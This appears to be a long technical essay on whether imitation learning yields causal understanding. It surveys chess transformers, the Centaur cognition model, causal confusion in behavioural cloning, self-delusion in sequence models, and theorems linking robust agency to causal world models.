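The chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues are closer to ordinary imitation. Their expert was Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through many continuations and evaluates the positions it reaches. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, and it played the move with the highest predicted chance. Without searching, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

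Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets, using a smaller model with 9 million parameters:

| What the model predicts | Puzzles solved | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each legal move | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Stockfish's best move (behavioral cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% |

Behavioral cloning did worst, but the reason may be the amount of training data rather than an inherent weakness of imitation. A position has about 30 legal moves, so valuing each of them gives roughly 30 times as many training examples as recording only the best one. When the researchers trained all three models on equal amounts of data, the results largely supported this explanation. The content of the labels may also matter, because a label that records only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the queen.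 The model that values positions has a separate advantage during play, because another program applies each legal move and gives the model the resulting position. The first step of look-ahead therefore happens outside the network.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method for estimating the value of a position. Their results show that it can learn to approximate the values, but not how it computes them. The training data contained positions and Stockfish's evaluations of them, but none of the lines Stockfish had explored. The network could match many of those evaluations using a different method.

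The effect of depth is weak evidence for step-by-step computation. Among models with the same number of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. But the 32-layer model did no better than the 8-layer one, and the 4-layer model did worse than the 2-layer one. More layers could also help a network combine heuristics.

Puzzle scores also don't show whether the model has learned how players choose their moves. To solve a puzzle, the model has to play every move of the solution, but it chooses each move from the current position alone, so it doesn't have to remember a plan. This sometimes caused trouble in winning positions. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so the model could start one winning sequence, switch to another on the next move, and prolong the game. Better labels might have reduced this problem, but it shows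 how a model can evaluate a position correctly without carrying out the calculation that justifies the evaluation.

The largest model was also much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, with a rating of 2299 against other programs on Lichess, compared with Stockfish's 2713. Given what researchers have found inside Leela, this network may well have learned some look-ahead too. Finding out would require the same kind of activation edits.

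### Simulating a weaker player

Unlike Leela and Stockfish, the Maia models are designed to predict what a human player of a given rating would do, including mistakes. Their developers train them on human games. Maia-2 receives the position and a rating band for each player, so researchers can keep the position fixed, change the rating and see how the predicted move changes.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Maia-2 represents less about a position when it simulates a weak player. The researchers collected over a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for stronger ones. Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across the 11 rating bands.

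The model's activations also contained enough information to choose better moves. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, which converts activations into moves, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers generally did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, which suggests that they had not simply learned to play chess better. A layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still found 80.0% of the best moves when used at the lowest.

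Beginners often lose a piece because they don't see that it is under attack. A model that reproduced their thinking would presumably not represent the threat either. Maia-2 represents the threat and still predicts the blunder, like the actress in Yudkowsky's essay.

However, this result is partly due to Maia-2's design. The first part of the network processes the board without using the players' ratings, which only affect the later layers. Information about threats can therefore reach those layers in much the same form at every skill level. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, so the model might still represent the game further ahead at some skill levels than at others.

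Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports a change that might seem to be just that. Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. The experiment removed each head in turn, measured the effect on the score of a particular move, and repeated this for ratings from 700 to 2500. If $m_l$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $l$, the average depth of the computation is

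$$\frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

For forks that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved steadily deeper as the rating rose, by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. The paper points out that human players also plan further ahead as they improve.

But a shift to deeper layers doesn't show that the model plans further ahead. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, and so did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the model gave blunders lower probabilities at higher ratings. Litman also measured how much further each puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move. If deeper shifts reflected longer plans, a mate in three should shift more than a mate in one, but the differences were 0.12 layers for a mate in three, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.15 for a mate in one, with overlapping margins of error. The kind of piece and tactic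 mattered more than the number of moves.

### Predicting how long players think

The time a player spends on a move reveals a little about the decision that led to it. A forced recapture takes a moment, and a risky sacrifice usually takes much longer. Allie, a transformer trained on game transcripts, predicts thinking time and resignations as well as moves. People who played against it on Lichess complained that it took too long to move when only one move was reasonable.

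In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two models that were similar except that one also received the time control, the players' remaining time and their recent pace. This information raised the share of moves predicted correctly only from 55.5% to 56.2% overall, but from 56.6% to 59.1% when players had less than 5% of their time left.

The clock helped more with predicting thinking time, cutting the average error from 3.45 to 2.33 seconds. The model also predicts a separate time for each possible move. Without that part of its output, the average error rose to 3.75 seconds. So the model had learned that some moves take people longer than others in the same position, the pattern Allie's opponents had found missing.

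Including the clock as an input also brought the model's blunder rate closer to that of human players. In positions from real games where players were short of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with the clock input blundered on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model the same positions but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

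The model therefore represents a connection between time pressure and mistakes, which it can separate from the difficulty of the position. This doesn't establish that real players would blunder 9.0% of the time if given more time, because nobody changed a real clock. Players who get into time trouble may differ from those who don't in ways that extra time wouldn't fix. A model could also predict long thinking times from the features of a position without representing any of the player's deliberation.

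### Outplaying the experts by taking a vote

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used Lichess games to train chess models that play better than every player they learned from. They found a simpler explanation for this than Sutskever's suggestion that a model trained to predict people might extrapolate to someone wiser than anyone in its data.

The explanation involves temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely moves. If the model gives move $a$ a probability of $p(a)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

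$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. At temperatures near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose three players each understand one phase of the game: the opening, the middlegame or the endgame. Every position has four possible moves, one of which is right. Each player always finds it in their own phase and picks at random in the other two. If the phases are equally common, each player is right half the time:

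$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Now train a model on all three players without telling it who is playing. In any position, one player knows the right move and two are guessing, so the best prediction gives the right move a probability of 1/2 and each wrong move 1/6. Lowering the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | Right moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
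| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 96% |
| Near 0 | 100% |

The model now plays perfectly, although none of the players does. It averages over the players' choices, and because the guesses are spread over all the moves, the knowledgeable player's choice gets the highest probability. This doesn't require a representation of why the winning move is good. This model would play worse if it predicted the players better. If it could infer from earlier moves that the opening specialist was playing an endgame, it would give each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, and lowering the temperature wouldn't improve its play.

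A majority vote removes only errors that differ from player to player. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model sampled at low temperature makes the same mistake every time.

The experiments fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third didn't surpass its players. The researchers suspect this is because players at that level make more similar choices, and they found that higher-rated groups varied their moves less in common positions. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of its experts.

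For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was much larger in a few positions, presumably because choosing the most likely move avoided a serious blunder.

Most positions after the opening occur only once in the records, so the model has to do more than count votes. It has to estimate what many players would do in a position that none of them reached, which takes a good deal of chess knowledge. But it can make that estimate without representing how each player chose a move. Zhang and colleagues claim only a "denoising of errors" and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

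### People's choices in psychology experiments

Psychologists design experiments to reveal how people make decisions, so the data from them provide a more direct test than chess games. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, described each experiment in words, and then trained a small set of added parameters to predict the participants' responses.

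They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists had built for particular tasks. The table gives the average log loss per response, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
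| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Its uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to respond.

Binz and colleagues consider it a harder test to have Centaur generate whole sequences of choices from its own earlier ones. One experiment they used, the two-step task, distinguishes two ways of learning. A participant chooses one of two spaceships, then looks for treasure on the planet it reaches. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other. Suppose the chosen ship makes one of these rare trips and the participant finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats successful choices will take the same ship again, while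 someone who considers where the ships usually go will take the other one, because it is more likely to reach that planet.

Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and others use a mixture. Centaur's simulated participants varied in the same way. This is better evidence about the decision process than a match on average scores, because different strategies produce different patterns of choices. It doesn't show that Centaur uses those strategies to choose, since a model could learn the patterns they produce without using the strategies themselves.

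Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested that possibility on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They kept the description of what happened on each trial but removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models on all four tasks, and on two of them even when given only the sequence of responses. Xie and Zhu had earlier found that Centaur also stayed ahead after they removed crucial information from the instructions.

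Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their test with a misleading instruction to always answer J is weak evidence for this, because participants' recorded answers plainly didn't follow it, and a good predictor should give the record more weight than the instruction. Their test with responses alone is stronger evidence, because Centaur can't have been simulating how anyone reasoned about a task it had no information about. It still predicted better than models psychologists had designed for the purpose, so some of its advantage must come from participants' habits, such as repeating or alternating answers. But it predicted significantly better with the full text in every comparison, so it also uses information about the task.

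Other critics argue that predicting behavior is not enough to explain it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic human cognitive limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, and concludes that it leads toward a general model of behavior rather than of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that other approaches may be able to match Centaur's results without explaining anything about the mind.

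One experiment in the original paper is partial evidence against the charge that Centaur would imitate anything. Participants predicted the choices of either other people or an artificial agent with similar statistics. Like the human participants, Centaur did much better with the people, at 64% accuracy compared with 35% for the agent. Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a first step toward a unified theory and a tool for developing one.

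A model can be useful in that way without sharing any mechanism with people. If it predicts choices better than an existing theory, the theory must be missing some regularity, which a psychologist can look for. The test with bare responses suggests that some of these regularities will be as simple as a tendency to press the same button twice.

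## How imitation can pick the wrong cause of an expert's action

People tend to repeat their last choice, which helps a model predict them. But a model that acts on its predictions can fail badly if it relies on this pattern, because it then repeats its own last choice instead of the expert's. This is one form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

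de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recorded driver very well. On the road it fails, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to watch the road, and it drives well.

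### Two accounts of the same records

Suppose the recorded driver brakes only for pedestrians, and a pedestrian is in the way in 10% of the images. The table gives the probability of braking under two accounts of what causes it.

| Image | Share of the records | If pedestrians cause braking | If the light causes braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| No pedestrian, light off | 90% | 0 | 0 |
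| Pedestrian, light off | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| No pedestrian, light on | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The driver may brake because of the pedestrian or because the light is on. Both accounts predict every recorded action perfectly, so both have a log loss of zero, and more records of the same kind won't separate them. Their predictions differ only in situations missing from the records. The clone meets one of these as soon as a pedestrian steps out, because it hasn't braked yet and the light is off. Switching the light on by hand and observing whether the driver brakes would show which account is correct.

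The tie is exact only because the light responds instantly. Suppose it lags by one image, and the driver makes five stops of 20 images each in a record of 1,000. The light then shows whether the driver was braking in the previous image, so it is wrong on the first image of each stop and the first image after it, or ten times in all. A model that knows only how often the driver brakes has an average loss of 0.325 nats per image. A model that uses the light as well as possible reduces this to 0.051. Watching for pedestrians would remove the remaining loss, so training still rewards it, but the light alone provides 84% of the possible improvement.

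### More information and worse control

de Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car out of a valley (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and three Atari games. Some imitators received the usual observations. Others also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. Poor prediction wasn't the reason. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen games better than the other network did, and played worse.

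The same pattern appears in another group's results from a realistic driving simulator. Two networks with the same design learned from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot, so that difference is less certain than the others.

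*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traced many imitation failures to a single cue, the expert's previous action. An imitator can often infer this action from two successive observations, even when it isn't given. For example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. Repeating the previous action correctly predicts what the driver does at every step except the one where the car starts moving, so a clone that has learned to repeat the previous action never pulls away.

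Wen and colleagues looked for this copycat problem by training imitators on six simulated robots and measuring how well a small network could predict each next action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts' on all six. On the Hopper robot, for example, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators trained on a running robot never started to move.

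To fix this, they trained a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, while training the imitator to prevent it. The second network also received the next action, so that training would not push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share. The full method raised the average reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A simpler version raised it to 683, even though its error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times the ordinary clone's.

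Past observations can still help an imitator. A single observation in these tasks doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and on five of the six robots the ordinary clones did better with two observations than with one. The remedy requires a designer who already knows which cue is misleading, and it didn't significantly improve performance when the input was images.

### Finding the cause by testing it

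De Haan and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require knowing in advance which cue is at fault. They trained one network to act while ignoring any given subset of its inputs, then tested which subset was best to ignore. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, or about a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong, so they tested a sample and estimated how much each input helped or hurt.

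"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two ways to test the subsets of possible causes. The first is to let the network act and record its total reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of attempts and identified the true causes. In Pong and one other Atari game, the network came to play as well as one that had never seen the number on the screen. The second is to ask the expert what to do in situations where candidate versions of the network disagree. This closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper but didn't work on the Atari games, possibly because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

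The more successful fix relied on rewards, which the records of the expert's behavior don't contain. Rewards also indicate which inputs are useful for the task, and these may not be the inputs the expert used.

A standard statistical test on the records alone failed when de Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, where the expert's decision depends on two quantities and the previous action is a distraction. The distraction shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707. The test then checks whether each input still provides information once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits, and the distraction scored highest. The previous state and action almost completely determine the current state, so the current state adds almost no information, even though the expert responds to it.

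### When the expert knows something the record omits

In all these cases, the input contained the true cause, except for what a single snapshot hides. A clone can match the expert's performance if no unrecorded factor influences both the expert's actions and their results, according to a theorem in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But experts often act on such factors. A doctor may choose a treatment partly because of how ill the patient looks, and never write that down.

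*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show how imitation can go wrong. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, but the records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. A model that predicts these records perfectly gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has chosen, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random and predicts the prize with the same certainty, but gets the frog half the time. The model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge that only the expert had, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

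Mistakes like this can also be hard to correct. In another example from the same paper, a player repeatedly pulls one of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model has learned these probabilities exactly but isn't told which lever is best, so each lever starts with a 20% probability of being the best.

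Suppose someone pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it was the expert, the pull favors lever 3 and the missing payout counts against it. The odds of lever 3 being best, relative to any other lever, change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2$$

If the model chose the lever itself without knowing which was best, it should update only on the missing payout, which cuts the odds that the lever is best to a third of what they were. The table shows the probability that lever 3 is best after several pulls in a row without a payout.

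| Pulls without a payout | If the expert pulled | If the model pulled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

A model uses the middle column when it continues its own record as if the expert had produced it. Each time a lever fails, the model becomes more confident in that lever and more likely to pull it again. Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of 20 pulls with such a model. It settled on a wrong lever in two of them, and in one it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. When they corrected the calculation so that the model's own pulls no longer counted as evidence, the model came to favor the best lever in all three games.

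The uncorrected model predicts the expert perfectly, but it wrongly uses $P(r' \mid r, a)$ in place of $P(r' \mid r, do(a))$. Kori and Russo give conditions for treating the two as equal, and the expert's unrecorded knowledge violates them.

Ortega and colleagues point out that a larger model or more data won't remove the bias. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of pulls and payouts wouldn't, because the expert's knowledge would still have influenced every pull. Their solution is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the answer gives the right action at each step. Recorded games can't provide this, because the recorded expert wasn't responding to the model's actions. The bias matters little if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

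The paper opens with an imagined example. A restaurant chatbot says cheeseburgers are on the menu, and a customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos instead. When asked again, the chatbot still says cheeseburgers. In text written by people, a confident statement is some evidence that the writer had grounds for it. A model trained only to continue such text may treat its own guess as if it had grounds for it too. The leading chatbots also learn from their own outputs in later training, so the argument applies to them less directly.

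### Whether scale cures the confusion

More data should help when the records contain some cases that distinguish the causes, as with the lagging brake light. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) tested a nearly identical problem. The networks received as input whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on a moment earlier, and three random numbers. Every network with at least one nonlinear layer eventually learned to brake for the obstacle and largely ignore the earlier braking, and deeper networks learned this faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem. So even when the correct rule fits the data best, whether a model learns it can also depend on how training searches for a solution.

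Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing 3D video games. Each model received the video and the player's earlier actions. To test how much a model relied on the video, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the actions unchanged, and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger models and models trained on more data generally relied more on the video, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. They suggest that scaling up may be a practical solution to causal confusion.

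The measure shows only that larger models were less prone to copying past actions. A model that reacted to an irrelevant poster on a wall would also score well, and scores kept rising after models had begun to overfit. The models also missed some actions that are crucial but rare in the records. One maze in the game Quake requires the player to press three red buttons, and without a written instruction to press them, the models consistently failed to press all three.

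Robots provide a better test because researchers can separate cues that always occurred together in training. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes. Told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

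The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so the look of a scene gives away the task. Xing and colleagues measure this with normalized mutual information, which is 1 if the viewpoint and the task determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it equals

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

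where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and it falls to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an episode belongs to, and so rules out half the tasks. Variety within each dataset dilutes this cue, and only overlap between them can remove it.

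Their experiment with a real robot arm fits this. They took π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second. When they swapped the camera positions, the model succeeded 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the camera position no longer determined which task the model did. In a simulation with a different model, they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

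Memory tasks show the same dependence on coverage. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code, which requires it to know how many buttons it has already pressed. When they trained its network to report that number, the reports became more accurate on the expert's recordings. On the robot's own attempts, however, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of codes it entered correctly fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to count presses from details of the way experts move. A probe tested only on expert recordings would have shown that the network represented the count very accurately.

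Predicting longer sequences of actions at once reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Showing the model only a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, worked better. Clumsy and expert attempts look much more alike when reduced to these moments, which a separate vision-language model chose.

Other recent tests of pretrained robot models suggest a similar problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task of packing a fast-food order in which models relied on how the table looked instead of tracking which steps they had completed. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as an unsolved problem for such models.

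*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. It reports that each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. It also mentions a dispute over whether these failures are causal or result from distribution shift. Both explanations imply the same gap in the records for the brake light, but they differ for the five-lever game, where complete coverage wouldn't help.

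Guo and colleagues add a case in which a small network learns to correct a large robot model from a human operator's takeovers. The small network is trained to predict the operator's action minus the large model's action. If it also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action. They prove that its best solution is then to learn the operator's whole action from scratch, whatever the training set. More data might make that solution good enough, but the small network still wouldn't build on what the large model can do. They fix this by leaving out that input.

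They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 99.6% of the time when controlling a simulated robot on selected tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies things like the camera, the lighting and the layout of objects. Nothing about the model was changed except its prompt. A system can therefore succeed almost every time despite such variations, but GPT-6 Astra has had a lot of training besides imitation, so the result doesn't show that predicting experts was enough.

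### Records of experts who experiment

The strongest reply to this argument is that some experts run experiments to find answers they don't already know, so their records include interventions and the results. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model trained only to imitate such experts can learn how to find causes that never appeared in its training data.

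In the main experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed with every episode. The expert set each variable in turn over five steps and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action based on those observations. D never affected E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but was the main influence on E in the test episodes. The imitator ran its own experiments, discovered the new connection and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best action more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

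This success is compatible with the argument about self-delusion. The expert starts each episode without knowing the pattern, so the choice of experiment reveals no hidden knowledge, and later choices depend only on results in the record. The same would be true of the levers if the recorded player had started out ignorant. That player would tend to abandon a lever that kept failing, and a good predictor would learn to do the same.

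The result depends on the imitator being able to intervene when tested. The imitator did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the variables or skip the first phase. The result also depends on varied training data. The original training episodes included 1,277 possible patterns of influence. With 428, the imitator still handled some new patterns, but with 195 it did poorly.

Imitators also needed explanations to learn harder tasks. In one task, objects differ in color, shape and texture, and the learner earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features. It has to find out which feature matters by altering objects and seeing what happens. Imitators learned to do this much better when they also had to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment.

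Explanations can indicate which cause matters when the actions fit several. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in all three respects, so neither the choices nor the rewards showed which one mattered. Imitators that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when tested with a different object unique in each respect, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Human text contains many such explanations, which is an advantage over records of actions alone. But the imitators followed whichever explanation they were given, so a mistaken one would presumably have misled them just as reliably. Experts can't always describe their own skills accurately, as was the case with Michie's crane operators and pilots.

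Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. They gave it a text version of the object game, with four worked examples in the prompt. If the answers in the examples were color and shape, the answer in the test game was texture. Chinchilla could solve such games only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as the answer was clear, Chinchilla did far worse on games where the answer was texture, the property the expert always tested last.

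These are small, tidy problems with few possible experiments, and the researchers leave open whether the approach would work in more realistic settings. The results still show more than the activation edits on Othello-GPT could. In Wu's terms, the imitator makes a new map from its own observations, though the map here has only five places.

How far the reply applies to other experts depends on what their records contain. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe many deliberate changes and their results, often with the reasoning. Chess records contain few such experiments, because players seldom give up a piece just to see what happens. Medical records are mixed. Doctors sometimes try a drug and change it if it fails, but they usually choose the first drug for reasons that the record only partly includes.

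## Theorems on when success requires a causal model

An imitator that relies on the wrong cause can fail when conditions change. Several theorems address whether an agent that keeps succeeding when conditions change, or when it gets new goals, must have learned how its environment works. These results are the most rigorous support for the idea that competence requires understanding, but they assume successful action rather than accurate prediction.

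### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system to control an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. Let $S$ be what the system does, $R$ the regulator's response and $Z = \psi(R, S)$ the outcome. They defined regulation as optimal when it minimizes the entropy $H(Z)$, so that the outcome varies as little as possible.

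They proved that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of what the system does:

$$R = h(S)$$

An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of outcomes. Suppose it sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes. Switching some of those responses to the one with the more common outcome would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, but the entropy is already at its minimum. All the regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always use just one of them without raising the entropy.

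This result is much weaker than the paper's title. A spring that pulls a gate shut responds the same way whether the wind or a child opened it. The gate always ends up closed, so the outcome's entropy is zero. The spring's constant response is also a function of the system's state, so by this definition the spring is a model of whatever opens the gate. Low entropy doesn't require success either, since a hunter who always misses has a perfectly predictable outcome. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

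Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state $S$, so it never has to infer it. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator sees some data $X$, keeps only a summary $M$, and then learns which of many possible tasks it faces. Suppose that whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different choices. If the regulator always chooses optimally and keeps as little information as possible, its summary must correspond exactly to the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$.

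The regulator must keep everything relevant to the tasks it might face, and its limited storage forces it to discard the rest. Its summary then resembles the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. This result describes what the regulator stores, but it holds only if the regulator makes perfect decisions and stores nothing it doesn't need.

### Choosing well when conditions change

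In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) require the agent to make good decisions under many changes to its environment, instead of requiring perfect regulation. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result.

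A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. A mixture applies different interventions with chosen probabilities. Let $\pi_\sigma$ be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing) after a change $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible policy. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best. Suppose its regret is at most $\delta$ after every mixture of local interventions:

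$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Then one can calculate an approximate causal model $P'$ from the agent's choices, and its errors satisfy

$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

where $pa_i$ are the values of the direct causes of variable $i$. The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The model covers every variable that affects the utility, including ones the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

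The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The list of variables includes all common causes, and the changes cover every variable that affects the utility.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, which excludes cases like the spring.
- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its own score. Predicting a label meets this condition, but steering a car doesn't.
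- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

Ceriscioli and Mohan have since argued that the result also holds when decisions affect the environment, in a paper cited by *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026).

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the extraction works. Half the patients at a clinic sleep badly. Of these, 90% are in pain, compared with 60% of those who sleep well, so 75% of all patients are in pain. Poor sleep may cause pain, or pain may cause poor sleep. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller without examining the patients. The doctor scores 1 for prescribing it to a patient who was already in pain or withholding it from one who wasn't, and 0 otherwise. The doctor should therefore prescribe it if more than half the patients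 are in pain.

Now suppose some patients get a sleeping pill that guarantees good sleep, and the others get an anesthetic that removes all pain. The doctor knows the proportions but not who got which.

| Treatment before the decision | In pain, if poor sleep causes pain | In pain, if pain causes poor sleep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Sleeping pill for all | 60% | 75% |
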